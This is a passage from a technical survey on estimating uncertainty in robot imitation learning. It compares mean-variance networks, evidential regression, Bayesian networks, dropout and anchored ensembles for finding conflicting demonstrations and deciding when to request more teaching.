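Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the field uses two words for too many concepts. They want to keep a model's uncertainty separate from its accuracy and from the scatter in the data. They also define reducibility relative to a stated way of collecting data. If $h[p_n]$ is the uncertainty after $n$ recordings and $\pi$ is the rule for collecting more, the reducible part is

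$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[h[p_\infty]\bigr]$$

which is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty that one would expect to remain after collecting unlimited data by that rule. In the warehouse, the reducible part is 0 if $\pi$ means more laps of the empty aisle and 1 bit if it includes meetings with other vehicles.

Nobody has unlimited data, so this quantity has to be estimated. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the average entropy and the mutual information as estimates of the irreducible and reducible parts, and show that these estimates can be far off. The errors were large at small $n$, even in very simple models that allowed exact calculation, because a model with few observations simulates unseen data poorly.

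They also warn that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether a model should be trusted, and that checking this requires outside information. Some later work builds this check into the definition of uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) does so by adding a bias term. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, start from all the functions that could plausibly have produced the data. Under squared error, their total is the sum of the average variance, the variance of the plausible means, and the squared distance between the centre of those means and the network's prediction. If the centre is 0 and every network in an ensemble outputs 0.5, the last term is 0.25, but the networks' disagreement is 0.

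Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial outputs, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Most methods tracked the spread of the plausible functions more closely than the total and missed the network's bias.

Even a perfect estimate of this total would not reveal every bad demonstration. The plausible functions are guesses about the process that produced the outputs, which in a demonstration dataset is the teacher. If the teacher drives straight into the obstacle every time, a policy that does the same has no spread, disagreement or bias by this measure.

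### Whether the estimates separate in practice

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in practice requires estimates that respond to different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods and compared how the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the same images. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. At the top of that range, the inputs flagged as most conflicting would be almost the same as those flagged as most unfamiliar. A teacher asked to recheck the conflicting inputs would then spend much of the time on good demonstrations of rare situations.

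Part of the overlap between the two kinds of uncertainty is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The two may well overlap in demonstrations for the same reason, since a slip often takes the robot into states it seldom visits.

Two separate estimators distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty better than one formula did. A method that measures how far an image lies from the training data was good at detecting corrupted images, and its estimates did not correlate with disagreement between human labellers. They had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary uncertainty of a plain classifier. The classifier's uncertainty is still a weak indicator of human disagreement, since nearly all the methods in the benchmark had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 with how much the labellers disagreed.

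The problem also occurs in regression. *HybridFlow* (2025) compared estimates on three regression datasets and found stronger coupling in networks trained with the usual Gaussian loss, which mean-variance networks use, than in its own method. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that the measure theory recommends for a task does not always work best.

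Young finds a more basic fault in ensembles. In a simulation where networks trained across many versions of a problem, the correct epistemic value was 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but ensembles of eight small networks gave 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end. The networks had all learned the same hedged prediction, so they nearly stopped disagreeing. For an ensemble that trains once on one dataset, Young analyses a linear model with more parameters than data points, where disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Halving that scale would reduce a variance of means from 0.64 to 0.16 with the same data. Practical networks fall between these two extremes, so the size of their disagreement is hard to interpret without a comparison to states where the right answer is known.

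Some evidence also suggests that better training can separate the estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part learns to predict the model's errors, and the aleatoric part learns how ambiguous the labels are. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. But the method needs a measure of ambiguity to learn from, such as several people's labels for the same example, and a robot with one teacher who demonstrates each situation once has no such measure.

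## Estimating how much the teacher's actions vary

A robot with one teacher can't compare teachers to judge how ambiguous a state is, but the recordings contain some of that information. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, extracted it with the mean-variance network, a regression network that outputs the variance $\sigma^2(s)$ as well as the expected action $\mu(s)$. Valletta later used this network to look for conflicting demonstrations.

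### The Gaussian loss

The first output can learn from the recorded actions, but nobody records a variance for the second one to copy. Nix and Weigend got around this by assuming that each recorded action is a random draw from a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution):

$$p(a_i \mid s_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(s_i)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_i-\mu(s_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(s_i)}\right)$$

Training looks for the outputs that make the recordings most probable. If the errors are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise. Leaving out a constant, this gives

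$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(a_i-\mu(s_i))^2}{\sigma^2(s_i)} + \ln\sigma^2(s_i)\right]$$

The first term is the squared error divided by the variance, so it shrinks as the variance grows. Minimizing this term alone would make the variance grow without limit. The logarithm term prevents this because it increases with the variance. The sum of the two terms is smallest when the variance equals the average squared error at that state.

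In Case B, with nine left turns and one accidental right turn, the mean is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.36. The loss per action is −0.01 if the network outputs a variance of 0.36. It rises to 0.18 for a variance of 1 and to 0.65 for a variance of 0.1. Underestimating the variance raises the loss more here than overestimating it.

A variance can't be negative, so the second output needs a function that keeps it positive. Nix and Weigend used the exponential. Valletta preferred softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which grows much more slowly. A raw output of 10 becomes a variance of about 10 with softplus and about 22,000 with the exponential.

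### Flagging a state or flagging an input

The variance belongs to a state. All ten recordings in Case B have the same predicted variance, 0.36, so a threshold on the variance flags either all of them or none. To find the slip, one has to compare each recorded action with the prediction. The standardised residual does this by measuring the distance in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{|a_i - \mu(s_i)|}{\sigma(s_i)}$$

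The standard deviation in Case B is 0.6, the square root of 0.36. The slip is 1.8 away from the mean and each left turn is 0.2 away.

| Case | Variance | Standardised residuals |
|---|---|---|
| A: five left, five right | 1 | 1 for all ten |
| B: nine left, one slip to the right | 0.36 | 3 for the slip, 0.33 for each left turn |
| C: ten straight ahead | 0 | undefined (0 divided by 0) |

In Case A, the variance is high but no recording stands out, so the method detects the conflict without flagging any recording as unreliable. This is correct because both turns were correct. In Case C, a real network would give a small positive variance and residuals near 0, so the method would flag nothing.

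The standardised residual has a less obvious weakness. A slip inflates the standard deviation that it is measured against. If a fraction $p$ of the recordings at one state take one action and the rest take another, the first group has a standardised residual of

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

One slip in ten recordings gives 3, and one in five or two in ten gives 2. With a threshold of 3, a single slip, however large, can be detected only if there are at least nine good recordings around it. A network can use recordings from neighbouring states to make up some of those nine, but there may be too few in rarely visited parts of the task.

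The size of the slip cancels out of the formula. If the tenth action were +0.6 instead of −1, a slightly weak left turn, it would still be 3 standard deviations from the mean, but the variance would be 0.0144 instead of 0.36. It therefore makes sense to use the variance to find states where the disagreement is large enough to matter, and the standardised residual to pick out recordings in those states.

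Nix and Weigend's first test shows the same gap between states and individual inputs. They trained a network on 1,000 artificial points whose noise level depended on the network's input, then tested it on 100,000 new ones. About 67 percent of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6 percent within two, close to the 68.3 and 95.4 percent expected of a Gaussian. But the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the individual errors was only 0.55. Even the true standard deviation, which they knew because they had generated the data, had a correlation of only 0.58, because knowing the noise at a state exactly still gives only the typical size of an error there.

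The second test used measurements of a laser's intensity. The only known noise was rounding error, which was at most 0.5 and roughly the same throughout the data, yet the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 6.92. Most of this predicted deviation reflected the network's failure to predict the laser. On new data, 12 percent of the errors exceeded two predicted standard deviations, compared with 5 percent on the training data. A threshold that flags few inputs in the training data can therefore flag many good inputs later.

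### Several action dimensions

A robot arm usually moves in several dimensions at once, so $a$ and $\mu$ become lists of $n$ numbers. The variance becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with the variance of each dimension on the diagonal and the covariances, which describe how the dimensions vary together, everywhere else. In the form that Valletta and colleagues give, the loss for one recording is

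$$L = \frac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma|$$

The earlier version in Valletta's thesis has a plus sign in one of the two brackets. With that sign and a single action dimension, predicting hard left when the teacher went hard right would incur no penalty.

The $n^2$ entries of $\Sigma$ can't be arbitrary, because some matrices would imply a negative variance in some direction. Valletta avoids this by using the Cholesky decomposition. The network outputs a lower triangular matrix $C$, which has zeros above its diagonal, and computes $\Sigma = CC^{\top}$. If the diagonal entries of $C$ are positive, $\Sigma$ is always a valid covariance matrix. The network needs to output only $n(n+1)/2$ numbers for $C$, or 28 for an arm with seven joints.

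Only the diagonal of $C$ has to be positive, but Valletta describes using softplus at the output to make every number in the triangle positive. Taken literally, this means no entry of $\Sigma$ can be negative, so the network could not represent a teacher who moves further forward whenever they move less to the side.

Valletta and colleagues later dropped the covariances and estimated one variance per dimension. This takes only seven numbers for seven joints, and softplus is enough to keep them positive. They combined the variances into a single score with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, variances of 0.3 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5.

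The shortcut of using separate variances works reasonably well for flagging states, but it can miss a bad input. Suppose a teacher's sideways and forward movements both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because the teacher always moves along roughly the same diagonal. One recorded action differs from the mean by +1 in both directions, and another by +1 sideways and −1 forwards. With the full covariance matrix, they are 1.0 and 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the second clearly doesn't fit. With separate variances, both are 1.4 standard deviations away.

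### Joint training can ruin the mean

The loss has a fault that Nix and Weigend described in the same paper that introduced it. Differentiating it with respect to the expected action gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(s) - a}{\sigma^2(s)}$$

Each recording shifts the predicted mean in proportion to its error divided by the predicted variance. Early in training, the network predicts the teacher's actions badly in some states only because it hasn't learned them yet. It raises the variance there, which makes the updates to the mean smaller, so it learns those actions even more slowly.

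*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) analysed how this reverses which recordings influence training most. If one recording has an error of 0.1 and another has an error of 1, the second produces a gradient for the predicted mean that is ten times as large under squared error. If the variances match the squared errors, the gradients are 10 and 1, so the recording that the network already fits well has more influence.

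Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. After ten million updates it still hadn't learned the whole curve, while training with plain squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000. Valletta had a similar problem with demonstrations. When the action and uncertainty outputs trained together, the predicted action drifted towards a constant value, although the uncertainty estimate looked right.

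This is worse than ordinary inaccuracy when looking for bad teaching, because it makes good demonstrations of a difficult manoeuvre look inconsistent. Seitzer and colleagues saw this in a simulation where a network had to predict how an object would slide. The network assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and largely ignored it. The researchers found that these data points were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions. Using this estimate to delete "noisy" recordings would therefore have removed what the network most needed to learn.

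The original remedy, from Nix and Weigend (1994), is to train in stages. They first train the mean alone with squared error on half of the data, then freeze it and train the variance on the other half, and finally train everything together. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, repeated the sine experiment and found that a warm-up on the mean alone fixed the problem. Whether they then froze the mean or trained both outputs made no substantial difference.

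Valletta and colleagues also train the mean first, then freeze it. They call this equivalent to joint training because the mean converges to the average of the samples either way. That is true of the ideal solution, but Seitzer and colleagues point out that losses with the same ideal solution can lead a real network to very different solutions, and the trouble Valletta and colleagues had with joint training is an example.

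Another option is to change the loss. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each recording's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treating this factor as a fixed weight during each update. The pull on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu(s)-a}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}(s)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the original loss, and with $\beta = 1$ the model learns the mean exactly as it would under squared error. The recommended starting value is 0.5. On a simulated robot arm that picks up objects, this setting reduced the prediction error for the object's movement from 0.00163 to 0.00096.

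Squared error predicted the mean most accurately, or statistically tied for most accurate, on all twelve standard datasets tested. The version with $\beta = 0.5$ did so on seven and the original loss on five. A researcher who mainly wants to find bad inputs therefore has little reason to let the variance influence the mean. The "Faithful" loss, which *CAAL* (2026) uses as a baseline, prevents the variance term from changing any part of the network that the mean depends on.

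*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same weakened pull for datasets where some target values are rare, and calls it "optimization laziness". *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) has the network output $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ instead of the mean and variance, which makes training more stable. However, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that this change in outputs can make predictions less accurate when the data contain no noise.

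### When the variance shrinks to nothing

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, 2026) didn't find the fault. In their experiments, joint training produced good means as long as it ran until the mean had converged. They suspect that other researchers stopped too early because they were monitoring the Gaussian loss on validation data instead of the accuracy of the mean. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a sine curve that remained unlearned after ten million updates.

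They found the opposite problem. A large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise, so both the training errors and the predicted variances go to zero. If a teacher slips in a state that differs even slightly from its neighbours, the network can learn to reproduce the slip there, so the slip has neither a high variance nor a large residual. This can't happen with two opposite actions in exactly the same state, because no single prediction can match both.

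Often only the scale of the variances was wrong. The networks still tended to rank them correctly, so multiplying them all by one number, chosen on held-out data, was enough to correct them. A correct ranking is enough for flagging the most uncertain 5 percent of states, but a fixed threshold would need the correction.

Jordahn and colleagues propose training an ordinary network for the mean, freezing it, and then fitting the variance on data not used to train it. Nix and Weigend swapped the halves of their data for the same reason. On one molecular property, the new method needed only 200 held-out points, about 0.2 percent of the training data, to beat networks that learned the mean and variance together. The tests covered molecules, photographs of faces and tables of numbers, but no robots. Consecutive time steps in robot recordings are nearly identical, so the held-out data should consist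 of whole demonstrations. Otherwise, the mean network will already have been trained on almost the same points.

Freezing the mean can also lose information needed to estimate the variance, because a network that learns only the mean may discard whatever doesn't affect it. In Valletta's two-dimensional test, the correct mean was close to 0 both where the labels conflicted and where they were all 0. A network could represent these two regions identically, and a variance output attached to its last layer couldn't then distinguish them. Jordahn and colleagues reduce this risk by also using the earlier layers as input to the variance output. Valletta's network avoids it by computing the variance in a separate branch that starts from the raw state.

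### Two correct actions and mixture outputs

Even a perfectly trained mean-variance network describes Case A poorly. Its Gaussian is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so its density is 0.40 for driving straight into the obstacle and 0.24 for each of the turns the teacher made. Valletta and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian doesn't fit equivalent action choices. They use it anyway because at this stage they only need one number for how uncertain a state is, and the variance is enough for that, though not for choosing what the robot should do.

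A mixture density network, which Bishop proposed in 1994, outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(a;\,\mu_k(s),\,\sigma_k^2(s)\bigr)$$

The weights add up to 1, and training again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded actions. For Case A, the network could place one Gaussian at +1 and one at −1, each with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The density would then be about 2 at each turn and almost zero at the obstacle. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, can also represent several choices.

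The total variance barely changes. By the law of total variance, it is 0.01 within the Gaussians plus 1 between their centres. The split is still useful, because variance mostly between the centres suggests distinct choices, while variance mostly within the Gaussians suggests unsteady control.

In Case B, the same flexibility makes the slip harder to find, so a network that models the teacher's actions better does not necessarily detect mistakes better. The network can fit a separate Gaussian to the slip, centred at −1 with a weight of 0.1, which makes the slip's residual 0. Only the low weight then distinguishes the slip, and a rare but correct choice would also have a low weight.

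Estimating the full shape of a distribution also takes large quantities of data, which is partly why Nix and Weigend chose a single Gaussian. A person teaching a robot may give only ten demonstrations.

### Actions from a list

For a robot that chooses from a list of actions, the network gives each action $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

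Training the model to minimize the negative logarithm of the recorded action's probability moves its predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If "left" and "right" are the only options, the entropy is 1 bit in Case A and 0.47 bits in Case B.

Entropy, like variance, flags a state, so flagging an individual input requires another measure, such as the input's surprise. This is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the recorded action, and entropy is its average. In Case B, the slip has a surprise of 3.3 bits and each left turn 0.15 bits. In Case A, every action has a surprise of 1 bit, so again no action stands out as a mistake.

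Entropy can also be high where the teaching is flawless. Jordahn and colleagues show that a smooth classifier must be uncertain near the boundary between two classes. If the difference between the scores for "grasp" and "push" changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary the network can be at most 73 percent confident, which is an entropy of at least 0.84 bits. A robot that must switch from pushing to grasping at a precise point will therefore be uncertain around that point, even if the teacher always switched at exactly the right moment. By contrast, a variance output can be low wherever the data are consistent, however the mean changes.

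### Evidential regression and its critics

The methods so far estimate only how much the teacher's actions vary. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), by Amini and colleagues, aims to estimate the lack of data as well, using one network and a single prediction. Instead of one mean and one variance, the network describes a whole distribution of plausible means and variances, called a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weighting above), which give

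$$\text{action} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

One can think of $\nu$ as the number of imaginary measurements used to estimate the mean. The more there are, the lower the epistemic uncertainty. The loss has one term for fitting the data and another that penalises the network for assigning a lot of evidence to wrong predictions.

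This would be very convenient for sorting bad teaching from missing teaching, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found that the data can't determine all four outputs. The fit depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the width of the predicted distribution, whose square is

$$w^2 = \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}$$

Different pairs of $\nu$ and $\beta$ give the same width. The table shows two of them, both with $\alpha = 2$ and $w^2 = 0.36$.

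| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.65 |

Both rows fit the recorded actions equally well. Someone acting on the first would check the recordings for conflicts, while a robot acting on the second would ask for more demonstrations. The penalty term isn't a sound basis for choosing between them, because it favours a smaller $\nu$ whatever the data. Meinert and colleagues show that the total loss can be minimised by sending $\nu$ to zero.

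In practice, training stops well before that, and the method often gives sensible-looking results. Meinert and colleagues traced this to the speed of learning. Large errors early in training push $\nu$ down quickly, so the epistemic estimate reflects how slowly the network learned each region. On data with a true noise level of 3, the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. When the noise varied between regions, the epistemic estimate included some of it. Conflicting demonstrations produce this kind of uneven noise, so the robot might ask for more teaching in a state where it already has too many contradictory answers.

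Meinert and colleagues suggest using the width $w$ as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty. They regard the method as a heuristic that gives decent results but don't advise taking its epistemic values literally. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) criticises a wider family of evidential methods. Its analysis doesn't cover the loss by Amini and colleagues, but it cites Meinert's result and suggests that the method's success is probably an artefact of how training runs.

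Evidential learning is still used despite the criticism. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond, calls it promising because it takes less computation than an ensemble. The paper also notes that research on extending the method to predict several outputs at once is limited, and cites only one study. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) attempts that extension, which any robot arm would need.

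## Estimating what the robot does not know

Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty measure the variance in expected actions across several versions of a network that all fit the training data. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the versions.

A policy with only two weights is enough to show how they can go wrong. Suppose a vehicle has two distance sensors, with readings $s_1$ and $s_2$ scaled so that 0 is the average, and steers by

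$$a = \theta_1 s_1 + \theta_2 s_2$$

The teacher gives ten demonstrations, all in a state where both sensors read 1. These demonstrations determine the sum of the two weights but not either weight alone. Later the vehicle reaches a state where one sensor reads 1 and the other −1. The action there is $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, and the demonstrations contain no information about it. A good method should give low epistemic uncertainty in the first state and high epistemic uncertainty in the second.

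### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Before training, a prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible. Bayes' theorem then updates it with the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The result is called the posterior. To estimate the uncertainty at a state, the software draws many sets of weights from the posterior, computes the action with each set and takes the variance of those actions.

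Suppose each weight in the two-weight policy has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher's actions scatter with a variance of 0.1. Before any teaching, the policy's action has a variance of 2 in both states. The ten demonstrations reduce the variance to 0.01 in the first state and correctly leave it at 2 in the second.

In a real network, the integral runs over every combination of weights. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the exact calculation intractable for large pretrained models, and Valletta considers Bayesian networks infeasible even for medium-sized problems.

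Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training brings $q$ as close to the posterior as possible by minimising

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior and limits how far $q$ moves from it. The method needs a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

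Its main fault comes from treating the weights as independent. In the two-weight policy, a larger $\theta_1$ fits the data only if $\theta_2$ is smaller by the same amount. Independent Gaussians can't represent this link, so the closest fit makes both weights, and therefore the action in the unvisited state, look almost certain. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes the same problem in networks, where this approximation can underestimate the variance between separate groups of training data.

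### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which helps to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on afterwards:

1. Train one network with dropout, so that each unit is off, say, 10 percent of the time.
2. Keep dropout on and run the network on the same state repeatedly, for example 10 or 20 times.
3. Use the mean of the outputs as the action and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty.

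They showed that this is a form of variational inference. It needs only one network, but each estimate takes many runs. In the two-weight policy, the variance from dropping weights depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, so it is the same in both states and doesn't shrink as the teacher adds demonstrations.

Networks with several layers do better than this, but not always well enough. Valletta trained a dropout network and an anchored ensemble, the method described next, on about twenty points. Both became less certain farther from the data. But when the points formed two groups with a gap between them, only the anchored ensemble became less certain in the gap. The dropout network stayed confident for inputs between −0.25 and 0.25, where it had no data. Valletta attributes this to separately trained networks differing where data are lacking, whereas switching off units in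 a single network changed little there.

This result comes from one tiny dataset, but theory predicts the same failure for variational methods. A robot could face such a gap in its data if its teacher demonstrated grasps at both ends of a table but never in the middle. Valletta's dropout estimates were also jagged because each input had its own random selection of units, so two nearly identical states can fall on different sides of a threshold by chance.

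### Ensembles and anchored ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different subsets of the data. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much memory to store.

The members can also end up too similar. Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls every member towards zero. The two-weight policy then has a single best solution, with both weights equal, so all the members reach it and never disagree. Valletta gives the example of radial basis function networks, which output 0 far from the training data. An ensemble of them would agree on 0 there, whatever the right action was.

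Anchored ensembles, which Pearce and colleagues introduced in 2018, change what the penalty pulls towards. Member $m$ minimises

$$L_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(s_i)\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\bigl\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(\theta - \theta_{0,m})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,m}$ is the member's anchor, a random set of weights drawn once and kept fixed, and the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ sets the strength of the pull toward it in each layer. The member's starting weights can serve as the anchor. In states that the data cover well, the data outweigh this pull. Elsewhere, each member stays near its own anchor, so the members disagree about as much as the prior implies.

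The table gives the epistemic variance for the two-weight policy, assuming a dropout rate of 10 percent and demonstrated actions that average 1.

| Method | Both sensors read 1 | Sensors read 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 0.01 | 2 |
| Variational inference with independent weights | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ensemble with ordinary regularisation | 0 | 0 |
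| Anchored ensemble | 0.00005 | 2 |

The anchored ensemble's uncertainty estimate is exactly right in the unvisited state and about 200 times too small in the familiar one. According to the theory, the anchors should vary more widely than the prior, so drawing them from the prior is only an approximation. Valletta explains that it becomes more accurate when the weights are strongly correlated, which is more likely in a large network. The error is harmless if the robot only has to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

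### Curvature and distance

The two remaining approaches start from a trained network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the data don't determine that weight well, and the Gaussian is wide in that direction. This gives the exact answer for the two-weight policy. In large networks the full calculation takes too much computation, so people usually apply it to the last layer only. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that this layer may lack the necessary information. A variance output on the last layer of a frozen network has the same problem.

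Distance-based methods measure how far a new state lies from the training states, usually in terms of the features that the network computes from its input. Keller and colleagues use

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where $z$ holds the features of the new state, $Z$ those of the training states, $k$ is a Gaussian weight that falls with distance, $K$ contains these weights for every pair of training states, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 far from all training states and close to 0 next to them. Computing it takes one pass through the training data and one matrix factorisation. It fails when the network maps an unfamiliar state to the same features as a familiar one, which is known as feature collapse.

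### Checking calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, a network might give a range for each action that should contain the teacher's action 90 percent of the time. To check this, researchers can hold back some demonstrations during training and count how many of their actions fall inside the ranges. If only 150 out of 200 do, or 75 percent, the network is overconfident. Repeating the count for ranges of 50, 80 and 95 percent shows whether it is overconfident at those levels too.

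The ranges have to cover both kinds of uncertainty because the held-out actions include the teacher's own scatter, so an epistemic estimate can't be checked by itself this way. An average can also hide a failure in rare states. If 891 of 900 actions from familiar states fall inside the 90 percent range, but only 9 of 100 from unfamiliar states do, the total is still exactly 90 percent.

Some robotics researchers use "calibration" more loosely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the rank correlation between a policy's uncertainty about a task and its success rate on that task. This tests only whether the estimates rank tasks in the right order, so multiplying every estimate by 200 wouldn't change the result.

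### Deciding when to ask for data

The order is often all that matters, because robotics has mainly used these estimates to decide when the robot should hand over control or request a demonstration. In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the robot carries out its own action only if two conditions hold, which *CubeDAgger* (2025) writes as

$$|a - a^{\pi}(s)| \le \bar\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^{\pi}(s) \le \bar\sigma$$

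The robot's action $a^\pi$, the mean of the ensemble, must be close to the expert's action $a$, and the ensemble's standard deviation $\sigma^\pi$ must be small. Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone, and the second, which they call the doubt rule, worked better. In future work, they wanted to relax the rule's assumption that unfamiliar states are dangerous.

They also gave no method for choosing the threshold. Kelly and colleagues derived a threshold from the takeovers in HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to intervene. They defined doubt as the length of a vector containing the ensemble's variance in each action dimension, and recorded it whenever the human took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values, because later takeovers involve policies closer to the final one.

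In simulation, they then started the trained policy in states with similar speeds and headings, some above the threshold and some below it. When it started above the threshold, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often. The threshold will depend on the supervisor, though, since a cautious person who takes over early will tend to produce a lower one.

An ensemble isn't necessary for this purpose. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, used dropout in a driving simulator. Their algorithm, UAIL, draws 20 samples of the steering and throttle commands, sorts them into bins and computes a score for each command:

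$$U = \bigl[\mathrm{TD}\cdot H\cdot \mathrm{VR} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SD}\bigr]^2$$

$H$ is the entropy of the samples, VR is the share of samples outside the most common bin, SD is their average distance from the most common value, and TD is the KL divergence from the samples one step earlier. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The human driver takes control when the score, summed over a short period, exceeds a threshold. If the samples disagree in the same way from one step to the next, TD is 0, and the disagreement raises the score only through SD.

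Twelve people supplied two hours of driving for each of three ways of collecting data. The resulting policies drove through intersections in a town not in the training data. The policy trained with UAIL succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when the software had added random noise to the steering and 44 percent when control had switched at random. UAIL also led to fewer infractions during data collection. But its median uncertainty score was only about 4 percent higher in the new town than in the training town.

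In *VR-DAgger*, Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) apply dropout to a diffusion policy that controls a simulated robot hand. After a failed attempt, their software runs the policy ten times at each time step with dropout on and averages the variance over the action dimensions. It then cuts a two-second clip around each of the three highest peaks in this average. The teacher picks the clip that most needs correcting and takes over from that moment in virtual reality.

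The table gives success rates in percent on the harder versions of the tasks, with 150 demonstrations or corrections in every case.

| Training data | Pan | Drawer | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30 | 79 | 84 |
| Corrections after watching whole attempts | 34 | 92 | 98 |
| Corrections after watching uncertain clips | 36 | 86 | 92 |

Showing the teacher only the clips produced nearly as good a policy as showing whole attempts, and each correction took roughly 40 percent less time to collect. Zurbrügg and colleagues did not compare these clips with randomly chosen ones, so some of the benefit may come simply from showing the teacher less video.

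### Judging inputs the robot already has

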